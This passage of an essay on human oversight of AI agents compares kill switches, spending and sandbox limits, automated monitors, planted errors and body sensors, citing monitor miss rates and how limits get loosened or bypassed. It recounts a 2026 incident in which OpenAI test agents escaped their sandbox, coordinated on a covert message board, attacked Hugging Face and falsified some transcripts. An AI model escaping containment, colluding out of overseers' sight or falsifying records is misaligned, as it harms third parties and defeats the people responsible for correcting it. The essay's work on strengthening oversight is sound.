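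Republican senator John Kennedy tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent in September, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

These proposals deal mainly with causal power, the first of the four conditions of effective oversight. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require any physiological or behavioural reading from the person who gives or carries out the order, and it is hard to see what one would add, since a frightened official may be right to order a stop.

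### Limits on reach and spending

The charity could cap its agent's account at €500 a day. If a trustee checks the statement every Friday, the agent can spend at most €3,500 between checks. The cap works without measuring the treasurer's pulse or detecting anything else about the person or the AI, because it restricts spending directly. However, the charity would have to pay the builder's €40,000 bill another way, and the treasurer could still pay it twice.

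Limits on software are more work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) as safe but demanding, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. So people loosen these limits. Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything in practice.

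Limits can also be built into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

A limit fails if the AI finds a gap in it. The Hugging Face incident, discussed below, is strong evidence that capable agents can find such gaps even when the company has tested the sandbox.

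### Monitors that watch the AI

An automated monitor observes the AI's actions, so it can catch a fault that the overseer never sees. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with such a monitor. A fast filter first passes or flags each potentially risky action, and a slower model then reviews the flagged ones. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

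If the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. The system stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It doesn't ask about every block because even rare false alarms add up. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a person had to review every false alarm from a thousand agents that each take one action a minute, she would have about four to review each minute, or 240 an hour.

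The monitor blocked 937 (89 percent) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. The testers stopped only six that the monitor allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. But these commands were obviously dangerous, and a person may have information that the monitor lacks, for example, that the charity has already paid the builder.

The monitor did worse on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history.

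Monitors also often miss deliberate sabotage. Axios reports that another Anthropic monitor, tested ten times on 40 simulated attacks, missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. The research organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. Monitors also use computing power, and somebody must respond to their alarms.

### Planted errors

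Planted errors can show whether a particular reviewer would notice a fault, which none of these other methods can do. Airports have used them for decades. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed such records from an Australian airport and found that detection declined over a shift when bags came through quickly.

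Planted images may also improve detection by making threats less rare. In a laboratory search task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Serious errors by most AI agents are presumably rare too, so an overseer who occasionally sees a planted error may look more carefully.

A good score on planted images doesn't guarantee a safe checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered the whole checkpoint and probably involved items harder to find than the planted images. A reviewer of an AI agent's work could likewise learn to recognise planted errors but miss others. The planted errors also include only the kinds of fault that the test's designer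 thinks of.

Planted errors take time to prepare, and they must not cause harm. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it did not run anything dangerous. The charity could occasionally plant a duplicate invoice and have the bank block the payment. But a score based on a few tests is imprecise. If the treasurer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent.

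### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators worked for METR, which received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment from the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information.

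People had several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team saw one of them using a message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using such a board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI cleared the board in early July while repairing an outage, then resumed its tests, and the agents built a new one. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

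If every member of the on-call staff had worn a sensor on 27 June, and it had shown them to be calm, awake and willing, a check like LICET's would have passed them and the evaluation would have continued. Neither Axios nor OpenAI suggests that they were otherwise. The staff had the power to stop the evaluation, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board.

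If nobody was watching the tests that weekend (11 July was a Saturday), a presence condition that paused unattended agents would have stopped them. A timetable could have done the same without a sensor, but a company that wants to run tests overnight would be unlikely to adopt either.

The alternatives would have done better or worse depending on where they were applied:

| Design | What it might have changed |
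|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Little, because there were too many actions to review |
| Second approver | More, if someone who knew about the May warning had reviewed the decision to continue |
| Manual stop | Nothing on 27 June, because the staff chose not to use it |
| Limits | A great deal if they had held, but the agents got around them |
| Automated monitoring | Probably an earlier alert, if it had covered these tests |
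| Planted errors | Perhaps a warning beforehand that staff underestimated such alerts |

Taking a body reading for every action would take too many people to be feasible. If 1,200 agents each proposed one action a minute, approving them all would take 1,200 overseers, each making 60 approvals an hour. At the same rate, approving only the 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent over about five days would have taken about ten people working round the clock for that period.

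Automated monitoring has the strongest case. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. The agents also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, although only on a small scale.

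An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff had already received one in June and let the tests continue. To address this, OpenAI's new rule is that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, 1,200 agents each taking one action a minute could still take 36,000 actions. OpenAI says it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases.

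The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied. Its emergency power excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger that power. This is plausible but not certain, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one.

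Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many tasks. A sensor on the person who answers one alert could support only real-time oversight. Someone had to connect the warnings from May and June, which meant more together than separately.

### Can a heart rate convey a reason?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that control requires more than putting a person in the right position, and they set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility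 for it.

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. For example, "We paid this bill last week" is a reason not to pay the builder. One way to test whether a system responds to that reason is to change only the reason. LICET should respond to such reasons, but it responds to the treasurer's pulse. If the bill has already been paid but she has forgotten, her pulse is the same as it would be for a new bill, and LICET authorises both payments. If she runs for a bus, her pulse changes but her reasons stay the same, and LICET may refuse the payment.

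A daily spending limit does better, even though nobody has to be watching. The trustees set it because they don't want one mistake to ruin the charity, and the agent's behaviour reflects that reason on every payment. The limit tracks that reason crudely, since it would also block a large payment that everyone wanted.

A physiological reading can still help apply a rule that people have already justified, such as a hospital's rule that an exhausted nurse may not supervise a patient's drip. The reading only indicates when the rule applies.

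A calm reading does little for tracing either. It may show which person approved an action, but not that she understood it.

### The designs and the four conditions

No design meets all four conditions of effective oversight. The table compares what each contributes.

| Design | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Yes, for the actions it covers | Only if she investigates | No | No |
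| Second approver | Yes, since either can refuse | Yes, if the second has other information | Partly, since one can cover for the other | Partly, since one can block the other |
| Manual stop | Yes, if it works in time | No | No | No |
| Limits | Yes, for whoever sets them | No, but she has less to know | No, but they hold while she sleeps | Partly, if she can't raise them alone |
| Automated monitoring | Only if it can pause the AI | Yes, with gaps | No, but she has less to watch | No |
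| Planted errors | No | Measure it | Reveal lapses | No |
| Body signal | No, and a bad rule can reduce it | No | Partly, best for alcohol and fatigue | No |

A body signal is therefore most useful as a secondary check on self-control. For example, a severe alert might go to an engineer at four in the morning. If a sensor suggests that she is drowsy, the system could also call a colleague while still letting the engineer pause the AI at once. A false reading would then wake only one extra person.

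Unease about a large payment could also prompt a second review, as described in the section on scrutiny. In both uses, the signal adds a check without replacing her approval or preventing her from using the stop button.

An employer can test whether a drowsiness sensor is useful by planting errors for reviewers to find. Suppose reviewers catch 100 of 200 planted errors (50 percent) in sessions that the sensor flags as drowsy, and 640 of 800 (80 percent) in the rest. That difference would be a good reason to call a colleague when the sensor flags a session. If both rates were about 75 percent, the employer should get rid of the sensor.

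The sensor should also have to outperform simpler predictors, such as the workload estimates based on the ship's records in the submarine proposal. In Anthropic's experiment, the number of prompts a tester had already seen was a warning sign, and software can count prompts without measuring anyone's body.
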